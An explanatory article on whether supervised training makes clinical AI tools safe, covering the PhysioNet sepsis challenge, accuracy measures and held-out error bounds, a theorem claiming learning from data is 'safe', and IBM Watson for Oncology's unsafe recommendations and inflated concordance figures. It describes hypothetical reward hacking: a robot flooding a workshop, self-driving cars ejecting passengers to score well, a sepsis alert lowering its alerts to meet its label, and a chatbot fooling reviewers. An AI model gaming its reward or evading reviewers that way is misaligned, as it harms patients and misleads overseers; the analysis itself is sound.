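# Does supervised training make deployed AI safe? Evidence from clinical decision tools

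## What is supervised training, and what does it guarantee?

Supervised training builds a predictive model from examples that are each paired with the answer the model should give, called the label. For example, a developer who wants software to recognise malignant tumours collects records of past patients, labels each one "malignant" or "benign", and has a computer search for a rule that predicts the label from the patient's measurements. Seldin (2025) calls supervised training the most basic and widespread form of machine learning in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen.

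Hospitals use many models of this kind as clinical decision tools, meaning software that gives clinicians a score, alert or recommendation about a patient. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, defines a similar term in its glossary, "assistive AI", as products that offer suggestions or information but leave the decision to a person. One of its examples is software that shows a radiologist where an abnormality may be.

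Statisticians can prove precise and useful but fairly narrow results about the accuracy of a supervised model. Some in the AI industry go further and hold that supervised training makes a system safe to deploy. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) even offers a proof that learning from data is "safe" in a sense it defines.

### From patient records to a tested model

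Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Doctors find it hard to recognise early, and studies have linked delayed antibiotics to higher death rates.

Teams in the 2019 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an international competition in medical data analysis, had to predict sepsis at least six hours before its onset. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef et al., 2020), written by the competition's organisers, describes a set-up that contains every step of supervised training.

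Training begins with records. The organisers took the records of more than 60,000 intensive-care patients from three US hospital systems and reduced each stay to hourly rows of 40 variables: eight vital signs, 26 laboratory values and six demographic facts.

The organisers computed the labels using a rule from Sepsis-3, a 2016 definition of sepsis as organ dysfunction caused by infection. The rule requires two events. The first is clinical suspicion of infection, which counts if blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics both appear in the record within a set interval and the antibiotics ran for at least 72 hours. The organisers dated the suspicion from whichever entry came first. The second event is organ failure, defined as a two-point rise within 24 hours on a standard score of organ function. A patient counts as septic if the organ failure came no more than 24 hours before the suspicion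 and no more than 12 hours after it, and the onset is the time of the earlier event.

A loss function puts a price on each wrong answer. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that its average over a set of cases is just the error rate:

error rate = (cases where the prediction differs from the label) / (all cases)

Counting errors this way treats all mistakes as equal, which they seldom are. In Seldin's example of a house fire alarm, a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade, while a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner, the value of the house. The Challenge organisers also worried about this, so they wrote their own scoring scale. It gave the largest reward for an alert six hours before the onset of sepsis, a growing penalty for failing to alert after that point, and a slight penalty for each alert on a patient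 who never developed sepsis.

Fitting means searching a set of candidate rules for one with a low average loss on the training examples. One simple candidate is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new patient the label of the most similar past patient. Its error on the training set is zero, because every training patient is their own nearest neighbour. Yet few people would want a hospital to copy their diagnosis from a single earlier case, as Seldin remarks, and a vote among several similar patients usually works better. A model's error on its training examples is too optimistic to count as evidence of how well it will do on new patients.

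The last step is therefore a test on held-out cases, which play no part in the fitting. The organisers published 40,336 labelled patients from two of the three hospital systems and kept hidden another 24,819 drawn from all three. The 104 teams submitted 853 entries, and the organisers ran each team's chosen entry only once on the full hidden set.

Running the test only once matters because if a team tries many models on the same test set and keeps the best, part of the winning score is luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer by a single trial shot. If enough poor archers try, one will hit the bull's-eye. A test set used to pick a model is no longer a fair test of it. To guard against this, Reyna and colleagues traced connections between email addresses and code repositories, and they disqualified teams that had secretly worked together. To keep the final test fair, developers who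 need to compare models usually split their data into three parts, one for fitting, one for choosing and one for the final test. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness*, a more recent study that reuses the Challenge data, follows that pattern.

### How to measure accuracy

A bare error rate lumps together missing a sick patient and raising an alarm over a healthy one. Clinical researchers keep the two apart, and a real test shows how. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, take as their worked example a later test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Such a test, on patients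 from outside the development data, is an external validation. If the tool flags every woman whose estimated probability is 10% or more, the counts come out like this:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

Three of the standard measures are fractions of this table.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags: 414 / (414 + 20), or 95%.
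- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged: 296 / (296 + 164), or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 414 / (414 + 164), or 72%.

A clinician looking at an alert mostly wants to know the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. Nearly half the women in this test had cancer. If only 5% of patients had the condition, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would drop to about 12%, or roughly seven false alarms for every true one.

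The other two measures use the predicted probabilities directly, without a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. For example, of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more malignancies than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

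A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

They also warn against concluding from good discrimination and calibration alone that doctors should use a model. That decision also requires a judgement about harms. Using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, and whether that is the right trade can't be determined from any accuracy measure. Results from the sepsis Challenge support the warning. At the two hospital systems that supplied training data, algorithms with a higher AUROC tended to score higher on the organisers' clinical scale (rank correlations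 of about 0.8). At the third, the correlation was 0.05, so AUROC was almost no help in predicting which algorithm would be most useful there.

### The guarantee for a finished model

Once training is over and the model will not change again, its true error is its error rate over the whole population that the test cases came from. Nobody can observe that rate, but the error rate on n held-out cases estimates it. The question is how far off the estimate can be.

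For a fixed model and the zero-one loss, each held-out case is like the flip of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, puts a ceiling of 2·exp(−2ne²) on the chance that the observed average misses the true one by e or more. Set that ceiling equal to a small probability d, solve for e, and the result is the guarantee as Seldin states it. With probability at least 1 − d,

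|true error − held-out error| ≤ √( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and d = 0.05, ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, whose square root is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if a model is wrong on 8% of 10,000 held-out patients, its true error is between 6.6% and 9.4%, unless the sample is one for which the bound fails, which happens at most one time in twenty.

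This result is strong for how little it assumes. The formula doesn't depend on the model's inner workings or size, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the same kind of bound for neural networks in the same way, by fixing the classifier and then applying Hoeffding's inequality. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With the 894 women in the ADNEX test, the margin is 4.5 points.

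The model does have to be fixed before the test, though. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) notes that the rule does not automatically apply to a sample used both to fit the model and to evaluate it. Choosing among finished models on the test set is a less serious problem, with a known correction. For M candidates, ln(2/d) becomes ln(2M/d). Picking the best of 430 models, the number of Challenge entries the organisers were able to score, would widen the margin on 10,000 cases from 1.4 points to 2.2. That increase is small, but the correction covers only candidates that exist before anyone looks at the test results. A developer who reads the scores, adjusts the model and tries again needs fresh data.

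### The conditions

The guarantee also depends on where the cases come from and what the loss function measures. Each of these conditions can fail in a hospital.

The guarantee holds only if the patients the tool is used on come from the same population as the held-out cases. Reyna and colleagues left out patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission to intensive care, so a test on their data, however large, guarantees nothing for those patients. Patients at a new hospital are also a new population. The Challenge algorithms generally did much worse at the hospital system that had supplied no training data, and their ranking on the clinical scale at the other two systems did not help predict their ranking there. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is a deployment shift, which machine-learning researchers usually call distribution shift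 or dataset shift.

A tool can also change the population by working as intended. Seldin gives the example of software that predicts network congestion. Once engineers reroute traffic in response to the predictions, they stop being true. A sepsis alert that prompts early antibiotics has a similar effect on the patients it flags. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a prediction model can harm patients even when its discrimination or calibration after deployment looks good, because a prediction that guides treatment can cause the outcome it forecast.

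The labels must also be defined in the same way, a condition that is easy to overlook because the formula has no term for it. "True error" here means the rate of disagreement with the label, which may not capture the target, meaning what users want to know or achieve. In the Challenge, a patient with no recorded cultures or antibiotics could not count as septic, however ill. A model that reproduced this labeling rule perfectly would have an error of zero, and the mathematics would still be valid if the rule were a poor one.

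Independence is the condition researchers can most easily violate by accident, by counting the wrong thing. The Challenge data held over 2.5 million hourly rows but only about 65,000 patients, or about 38 rows per patient. Rows from the same patient are not independent, because a patient's condition at noon is a good guide to their condition at one o'clock. Using the number of rows as n in the formula would make the margin about six times too narrow. Using the number of patients is much safer, though the margin is probably still a little too narrow, since patients on one ward share staff, equipment and infections.

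Finally, the guarantee applies to an average. If 2% of 10,000 held-out patients have sepsis, a model that never raises an alert has an error rate of 2%. The guarantee puts its true error below 3.4%, even though the model misses every case of sepsis. One can apply the same formula to sensitivity, but n is then the number of patients with sepsis, which is 200, so the margin grows to nearly ten percentage points. Errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients while the overall rate stays low.

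The average loss is harder still to estimate when mistakes are rare and very harmful. The formula above assumes that no single loss exceeds 1. If losses can be larger, the margin grows in proportion. In Seldin's fire alarm example, where the possible loss is a house, 10,000 test cases would leave the average loss uncertain by about 41,000 kroner per case, around twenty times the cost of calling the fire brigade. Sharper inequalities can narrow this margin when the losses vary little, but a test that includes few disasters gives little information about them.

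### Three meanings of "supervision"

In machine learning, "supervised" means only that a model is fitted to labels, not that somebody watches over it, as the word suggests in everyday speech. The labels can come from an automatic rule. In the sepsis Challenge, experts had drawn up the Sepsis-3 criteria, but the organisers' code applied them to the charts to produce the labels.

People also use the word "supervised" when experts choose or write the labels, for example when radiologists mark tumours on scans. This can bring the label closer to the target, and it may be the best method available where no laboratory test exists. How close the label gets has to be measured separately. The held-out guarantee is the same whether the labels came from specialists or from a billing code.

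In the everyday sense, "supervised" describes a tool overseen in use by a clinician who can overrule it. The FDA glossary distinguishes this from supervised training in its entry on the "human in the loop", where people continue to interact with the model. In supervised machine learning, people contribute mainly by labelling the data, and the algorithm then trains on its own. A clinician who oversees the model might catch its errors or come to trust it too much. The held-out error reflects neither effect, because it measures the model alone. Old records cannot show how often doctors err after seeing the model's score, because no doctor in those records had seen it.

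## Why do some in industry hold that supervision makes AI safe?

Few people in the AI industry have said explicitly that supervised training makes a system safe. The plainest statement is "Learning from data --- safe", on a slide in Shalev-Shwartz's *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*. Shalev-Shwartz is a computer scientist who also works at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, and the slides summarise the 2020 paper that offers a proof of the claim. Companies more often make the softer claim that people can trust a system because experts taught or checked it.

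### What companies have said

After its Watson system won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, IBM sold versions of it for cancer care, law, tax and customer service. In Leaf's *IBM Watson* (2016), a Fortune interview, the head of the Watson business, David Kenny, explained how the system had learned to read medical papers. Watson first looked for common phrases and linked them, and people then told it which links were right. "The human annotation is critical here," Kenny said. He added that at the start there was "no way that I would trust the system to do unsupervised learning", in which a computer looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

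Kenny was describing how to make a system read accurately and made no promises about patients. Still, the reasoning has some force, because when experts supply the answers, a developer can count how often the system's answers differ from theirs. A program that only groups similar patients has no recorded answers to check against, so its users have more trouble detecting its errors. Kenny added that IBM trained a separate Watson for each field with the help of specialists, such as Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center for oncology, because a system with a clearly defined domain is more likely to find the right answer.

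Companies that offer language models for health now make a similar appeal to experts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times. The company wrote, "This physician-led approach is built directly into the model," and described the result as "support that people can trust". This is about as close as a large developer has come to saying that a model deserves trust because doctors taught it. However, the same announcement says that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

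The meaning of "built directly into the model" is less clear. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the physicians' feedback becomes rubrics, or marking schemes, which researchers use to measure the quality of answers. This sounds more like testing the model than teaching it, though company executives described the physicians' role as both, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The difference matters because a rubric only scores the model's answer and, unlike a label, doesn't supply one.

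Some safety claims rest instead on testing and other safeguards. In *Built For Trust*, a web page for healthcare executives, Hippocratic AI answers "Yes" to whether its phone agents are safe to use with real patients. It says that more than 7,500 licensed clinicians have made over 725,000 test calls, grading each response on a scale from correct to fatal. It also says that the agents pass difficult calls to a nurse and don't diagnose or prescribe. A company could offer all of these safeguards for a model trained in any way, so they don't support supervised training in particular. They are probably better evidence of safety than the training method would be, though the page doesn't give the number of calls that received each grade.

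OpenAI also had physicians try ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its release. The physicians rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, the company told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*). If each conversation counts once, about 28 fell short, and the percentage doesn't show how badly.

Such figures can influence regulators. Doctronic, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals in a Utah pilot programme, gave the state a comparison of its AI's treatment plans with those of physicians in 500 urgent care cases. The plans matched in 99.2% of cases, and Utah officials said the analysis helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the pilot, the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's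 recommendations to renew. Planning urgent care and renewing a prescription are different tasks, so the two figures don't show a decline, and the first was weak evidence about how the pilot would go.

### The argument as a theorem

Many AI practitioners have seen no need for a safety argument because the systems they built seemed too limited to be dangerous. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng also noted that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, but did not claim that supervision made it safe.

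Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a version of the claim that supervision makes AI safe. They start from the alignment problem, which arises when the goal a designer gives a system leaves out something the designer cares about. In their opening example, a robot earns a reward of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and it floods the workshop to maximise its chance of the reward. They accept that a powerful enough optimiser will find some gap in almost any reward. But they object that the usual definition of the problem is too broad, because it covers every harm that follows from a technology and so makes all technology unsafe.

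They therefore distinguish two kinds of misalignment. It is "strategic" if the learner changes the world to increase its reward, and "agnostic" if training does not affect the world and the harm comes later, as a side effect. Their example of agnostic misalignment is Netflix, which fitted a recommendation system to data about its viewers and only afterwards saw binge viewing emerge. They put this in the same class as the methane from cattle farming.

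The split corresponds to two ways of training. "Learning from data" means fitting a rule to examples from a fixed source. In "learning from experience", usually called reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions that affect what happens next and looks for a way of acting that earns the most reward. Only the second kind of learner can do better by changing the situations it will face.

A thought experiment in the paper shows how that could go wrong. Millions of self-driving cars keep learning on the road, with rewards for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping close to the speed limit. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and cruise along the highway at exactly the speed limit. They score excellently on all three measures while carrying no one, because nobody thought to include a reward for carrying people.

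The theorem needs three definitions:

- An alignment verifier is a function that takes a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to humans and 0 if it is not.
- A buffered environment is a separate world, such as a simulator, in which the learner has the same observations and actions as in the real world but the states are different.
- A learner is non-strategic if it trains in a buffered environment and ends up with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) under which a random sequence in that environment is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

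Theorem 1 is that learning from data is non-strategic. The proof is short, and for a sepsis model it goes like this.

1. Let the training records be the buffered environment. Each state is a pair (x, y), where x is a patient's measurements and y is the label.
2. Treat the model's prediction, h(x), as its action, and let the reward be the average loss with a minus sign. Maximising the reward is then the same as minimising the loss.
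3. The environment picks patients at random from the records, whatever the model predicts. The choice of h therefore has no effect on which pairs (x, y) turn up.
4. The verifier's input consists of states and leaves out actions, so its verdicts are the same for every h. If the records were acceptable to begin with, they stay acceptable under any model.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof is valid, but step 4 doesn't depend on how accurate the model is or whether it was trained. The step would also hold for a sepsis model that never raises an alert, one that flags exactly the wrong patients, or a rule chosen at random.

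This happens because the verifier has no access to the model's actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that they can define the verifier on states alone without loss of generality. That is reasonable in the real world, where actions affect later states. If doctors withhold antibiotics from a septic patient, the patient's later blood pressure will probably show it. But in the environment that the proof constructs, no later state depends on the model's output, so the verifier cannot detect a missed case. If the state included the model's prediction, the verifier could tell a good model from a bad one, and the proof would no longer work.

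The theorem also does not depend on labels from experts. Its definition of learning from data includes unsupervised and self-supervised learning, and one of the paper's examples is BERT, a language model that learns by guessing hidden words. In *4 AI revolutions in AI happened in the last 4 years*, a later talk that repeats the "safe" line, Shalev-Shwartz calls the next word of a text a "fake label". Kenny trusted Watson more because people had corrected it, and would not have trusted it to find patterns alone. The theorem's safety conclusion applies equally to both methods, so it does not support the view that labelling by experts is what makes a system safe.

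The paper acknowledges that a non-strategic learner can still cause a catastrophe once people deploy it. It classes any such harm as either malicious use or a "butterfly effect", and holds that neither is specific to AI. This classification fits the paper's example, in which self-driving cars perform as designed, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. It fits much less well when a sepsis alert fails to go off while a patient deteriorates. Nobody has misused the alert, and the path from the error to the harm is short. The model has made a mistake, and the classification has no natural category for mistakes, which are the main thing a hospital would want to know about.

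In fairness, the paper addresses a specific theoretical problem, and its conclusion puts "safe" in quotation marks. Unlike the cars, a learner that only fits a rule to fixed records has no opportunity to rearrange the world. The problem arises when people repeat the word without its definition, as the slide does.

A second theorem in the paper is closer to what a hospital needs. Suppose a person watches sequences that a finished policy produces in a simulator and can tell whether each one is acceptable. If the person watches at least ln(1/ν)/δ random sequences and approves them all, then with probability at least 1 − ν the policy is acceptable in all but a fraction δ of cases. With ν = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, that means about 3,000 sequences. The result holds however the policy was trained, because the person judges only what it does.

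The weak point is the assumption that a reviewer can recognise harm. This has been called "the matrix problem", after the film, and illustrated with a chatbot that learns to make people happy by slowly making them less intelligent. A reviewer would see cheerful conversations and approve them. Physicians who grade a health chatbot's answers face a milder version, because they can read the text but usually can't see what happened to the patient.

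### Accuracy on rare cases

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a later paper by two of the theorem's three authors, discusses safety in the ordinary sense and doesn't treat learning from data as enough. It says that training that minimises expected loss "can be deeply misleading for safety", and gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing traffic. If such a scene has probability p, getting it wrong every time adds only about p to a system's average loss, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. The reported time between failures may look fine, yet the system will fail again whenever the scene recurs.

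Their remedy is to change what training aims at. In place of the average loss over all examples, they minimise the average loss within the worst type of scene:

maximum over scene types s of (average loss on variations of s)

Mobileye uses an AI agent, Meteor, to find the types of scene its model handles badly. Meteor examines the model's failures and proposes a description of what they have in common, such as pedestrians whose legs are out of view. It then retrieves or generates more scenes that fit the description, checks that the model does badly on those too, and feeds them back into training. The check is needed because some failures come from a wrong label or a single odd frame, and training harder on those would make the model worse.

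Collecting more data would also help, but slowly. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a small neural network for which 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct labels. Each common example shows only one of the two labels, so these examples keep pushing the network in random directions, and this noise drowns out what it could learn from the rare ones. The number of training steps needed to learn a rare case grows with 1/p², where p is how often the case occurs, so a case that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps. The paper was written with driving in mind, and its network is much simpler than commercial ones. But clinical records also have ambiguous labels and rare cases, since doctors disagree about diagnoses and some illnesses are rare.

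In the talk on AI revolutions, Shalev-Shwartz also proposes a fixed set of rules as part of Mobileye's approach to driving. The rules override the driving policy whenever the car enters a state they define as unsafe, such as following too closely. One reason for them is that recorded data can't show whether a driving policy is safe, because other road users react to what the car does. A simulator could model their reactions, but then somebody has to validate the simulator. This proposal is consistent with the talk's description of learning from data as "safe", because the word has a different meaning there.

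### What supervised training does rule out

The theorem does identify a real advantage of supervised training. A model trained on old records can't learn that changing the patients or their doctors would improve its score.

In the 2019 sepsis Challenge, a patient without recorded cultures and antibiotics could not be labeled septic. If an alert kept learning on the wards and was rewarded for agreeing with that label, it could raise its score by issuing fewer alerts. If fewer alerts led doctors to order fewer cultures, fewer patients would meet the definition, and more of the system's "no sepsis" predictions would be correct. A model fitted to old charts can't learn this strategy, because the doctors had already decided whether to order cultures. It may still reproduce the label's flaws, but it can't learn to raise its score by making them worse.

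This protection comes from training on finished records and has little to do with the labels. Suppose a hospital used reinforcement learning to choose drug doses for sepsis, with survival as the reward, but trained the system entirely on old charts. That system couldn't experiment on patients during training either. However, the charts contain no outcomes for doses that doctors never gave, so its estimates for unusual treatments would be partly guesswork. A supervised model loses some of this protection if the hospital keeps refitting it to new charts, because its alerts will have influenced which tests doctors ordered, and those orders help determine the new labels.

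A frozen model also can't drift. The FDA noted in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had cleared or approved were typically "locked" before marketing, and that later changes to the algorithm would probably need a new review. An adaptive algorithm may later give a different output for the same patient data than it did when the agency cleared it. Locking means the hospital runs the model the developer tested, as the guarantee for held-out cases also requires.

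Freezing and supervision are separate choices, however. A developer can freeze a model trained by any method, and can keep updating a supervised one. Kenny, despite emphasizing human annotation, admired systems that never stop learning, and told Leaf that weather forecasts had improved because the software adjusts itself after every wrong prediction. Under final FDA guidance described in Healthcare Dive, a manufacturer can also propose certain modifications in advance and make them after the device is on sale. This could let a developer correct an outdated model, but with less of the certainty that locking provides.

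### The premises the argument needs

A more careful version of the industry's argument would be that a model is safe to use on patients because experts supplied the right answers, the model reproduces them on cases it has not seen, and nobody has changed the model since. These three reasons can all be true and the conclusion still false, so the argument needs three more premises.

One assumption behind this view is that the training labels measure what users want to know, which is whether the advice will help. But when physicians rate a chatbot's reply, they judge whether it looks right to them, and a reply can look right and still rely on a detail that the patient got wrong.

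Use also has to resemble training, and a hospital can't learn from any theorem whether its own patients meet that condition. Doctronic's 500 urgent care cases, for example, might be typical of urgent care and still be a poor guide to prescription renewals.

The last premise is that good predictions lead to good actions. Kenny's hope of applying the lessons of weather forecasting to cancer shows how easy it is to take this for granted. A forecast of rain doesn't affect the clouds, and by the next day everyone can see whether it was right. But a prediction about a patient is useful only if it changes what somebody does, so even a correct warning achieves nothing if the doctor already knew or has no better treatment to offer. When a doctor does act on a warning, nobody can see how the same patient would have done without it.

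## What happened when cancer specialists trained a treatment adviser?

Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer treatment adviser, is a good test of Kenny's view that a system can be trusted when experts supply its answers. Watson's experts worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, one of the world's most respected cancer hospitals. IBM signed a training agreement with the hospital in 2012 and began selling the software in Asia a few years later, when it covered only a handful of cancers.

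### How the doctors supplied the answers

A hospital entered a patient's details, either through a link to its medical records or by hand. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports that the breast cancer module could use 270 attributes, such as family history, tumour characteristics and earlier treatments. The software then listed treatments in green ("recommended"), orange ("for consideration") or red ("not recommended"). It showed published studies beside the options as supporting evidence.

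STAT, a medical news site, found in September 2017 that the ranking came entirely from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, although some customers assumed it came from those studies. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida described the software to patients as "a worldwide consultation". According to STAT's investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the software searches the literature in a separate step to find papers to accompany the recommendation.

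The studies Watson displayed did not always support its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw Watson recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors normally give taxanes only to patients whose cancer has spread there, and the study Watson displayed in support was about such patients.

The doctors' rankings served as Watson's labels. STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists write labels for bladder cancer, with five IBM engineers across the table. The doctors soon came to patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and there was little evidence for the alternatives. The doctors still had to pick a colour, although Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said,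 "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence."

The same green label could therefore rest on several randomised trials or on one afternoon's discussion. The training also did not take into account whether patients lived or died after a treatment. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, said openly that the hospital follows trials where they exist, and that where they don't, the experience of doctors who have treated thousands of patients is the next best thing. That is a reasonable way to practise medicine, but it means the label records what one hospital prefers, whereas the adviser is meant to identify the treatment that will help a particular patient most.

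Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, class Watson for Oncology as a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning, so it was not a pure case of supervised training. Its record is therefore better evidence about answers supplied by experts than about fitting models.

### The internal slides

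In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, gave two internal presentations that were far more critical than anything IBM was telling customers. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) quotes from both. According to the slides, IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

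Norden largely blamed the training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases of patients they had made up. For the eight cancers in the July slides, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian to 635 for lung, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. Some recommendations also departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a standard American reference.

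These are small numbers for the task. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, which is more than the number of lung cancer cases. Even if 106 cases were used as a test set, the held-out guarantee would have a margin of 13 percentage points. The guarantee would not apply to invented patients, however many there were, because they are not a random sample of any population.

Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that the project started with historical cases in 2014, and that IBM then judged synthetic ones more suitable. The reason was that cancer treatment changes quickly, so an old record may show a treatment that no doctor would now choose. That is a fair objection to using old treatment decisions as labels, but an invented patient has no outcome, so nobody can check whether the recommended treatment worked. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher, told STAT that somebody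 should at least have checked that the synthetic cases resembled real ones.

In the best-known error in the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

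Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that this recommendation was part of IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. Advisory Board (2018) reports that the hospital believed the same of the other unsafe recommendations cited in the documents. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the slides. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, states that no patients came to harm. That may be true, but the slides don't establish it. As of September 2017, IBM had published no study of how the software affected patients, so harm could have gone unnoticed.

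Something similar to the bevacizumab error happened with a real patient's record. When Suwanvecho and colleagues ran past cases from a Bangkok hospital through Watson, it suggested an option that included bevacizumab for one patient with advanced lung cancer. A panel of oncologists rejected this option because of the bleeding risk and the cost. The software didn't endanger the patient, because the treating doctors had chosen a treatment without seeing its advice.

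IBM disputed STAT's account, telling Fortune that it was "not an accurate or timely representation". The company said Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers. It also said 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017. IBM said it had improved the products in response to client feedback, new scientific evidence, and new cancers and treatment alternatives. It had issued 11 software releases in the past year, adding, among other things, national guidelines for cancers from colon to liver. IBM said it remained "absolutely committed" to Watson Health.

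The added guidelines answer part of Norden's criticism. The rest of the reply is about the size and pace of the business and doesn't address who wrote the labels or how many cases they covered. IBM no longer sells Watson for Oncology, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

### How often doctors chose the same treatment

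IBM's main public evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which a tool's advice matches that of a group of doctors. On its blog, IBM promoted concordance rates of 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer at a hospital in Bangalore.

Other hospitals got very different results. Wu and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of the software, conducted in China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. The table lists some of the studies that report the two levels of agreement separately.

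| Country | Cancer | Cases | Doctors' choice was "recommended" | Doctors' choice was "recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| China | Colorectal | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| China | Lung | 149 | 42% | 66% |
| South Korea | Gastric | 322 | 73% | 87% |
| China | Gastric | 235 | 43% | 55% |
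| South Korea | Prostate | 201 | 53% | 74% |

Studies that give a single figure vary even more. In South Korea, concordance was 23% for 95 breast cancer patients and 92% for 405 lung cancer patients. A Chinese study of seven cancers found 96% concordance for ovarian cancer and 12% for gastric cancer, though it had only 24 ovarian and 42 gastric cases. In Denmark, doctors at one hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, according to Scientific American, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

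Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies and found that Watson's advice matched the doctors' choice in 81.5% of cases if treatments labelled "for consideration" count as matches, and in 52.7% if they don't. Those two figures come from slightly different sets of patients, so the 1,738 cases with complete data give a cleaner comparison. The doctors' choice was green (recommended) in 55% of them, orange (for consideration) in 29% and red (not recommended) in 10%, and Watson didn't offer it in the remaining 6%. A company could truthfully report either 84% or 55% agreement from these cases, depending on whether it counted orange as a match.

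Leaving out difficult cases also raises the concordance figure. The Chinese lung cancer study in the table began with 182 patients, but its researchers excluded 33 whose cases Watson did not support. Counting those as mismatches would have lowered concordance from 66% to about 54%.

Norden knew about such problems. According to Fierce Biotech's *IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options*, Norden said publicly that the Indian breast cancer study wasn't designed to show whether the machine or the doctors were right, but that its result validated the system as useful. In the internal slides, Norden described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

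### Why agreement varies from place to place

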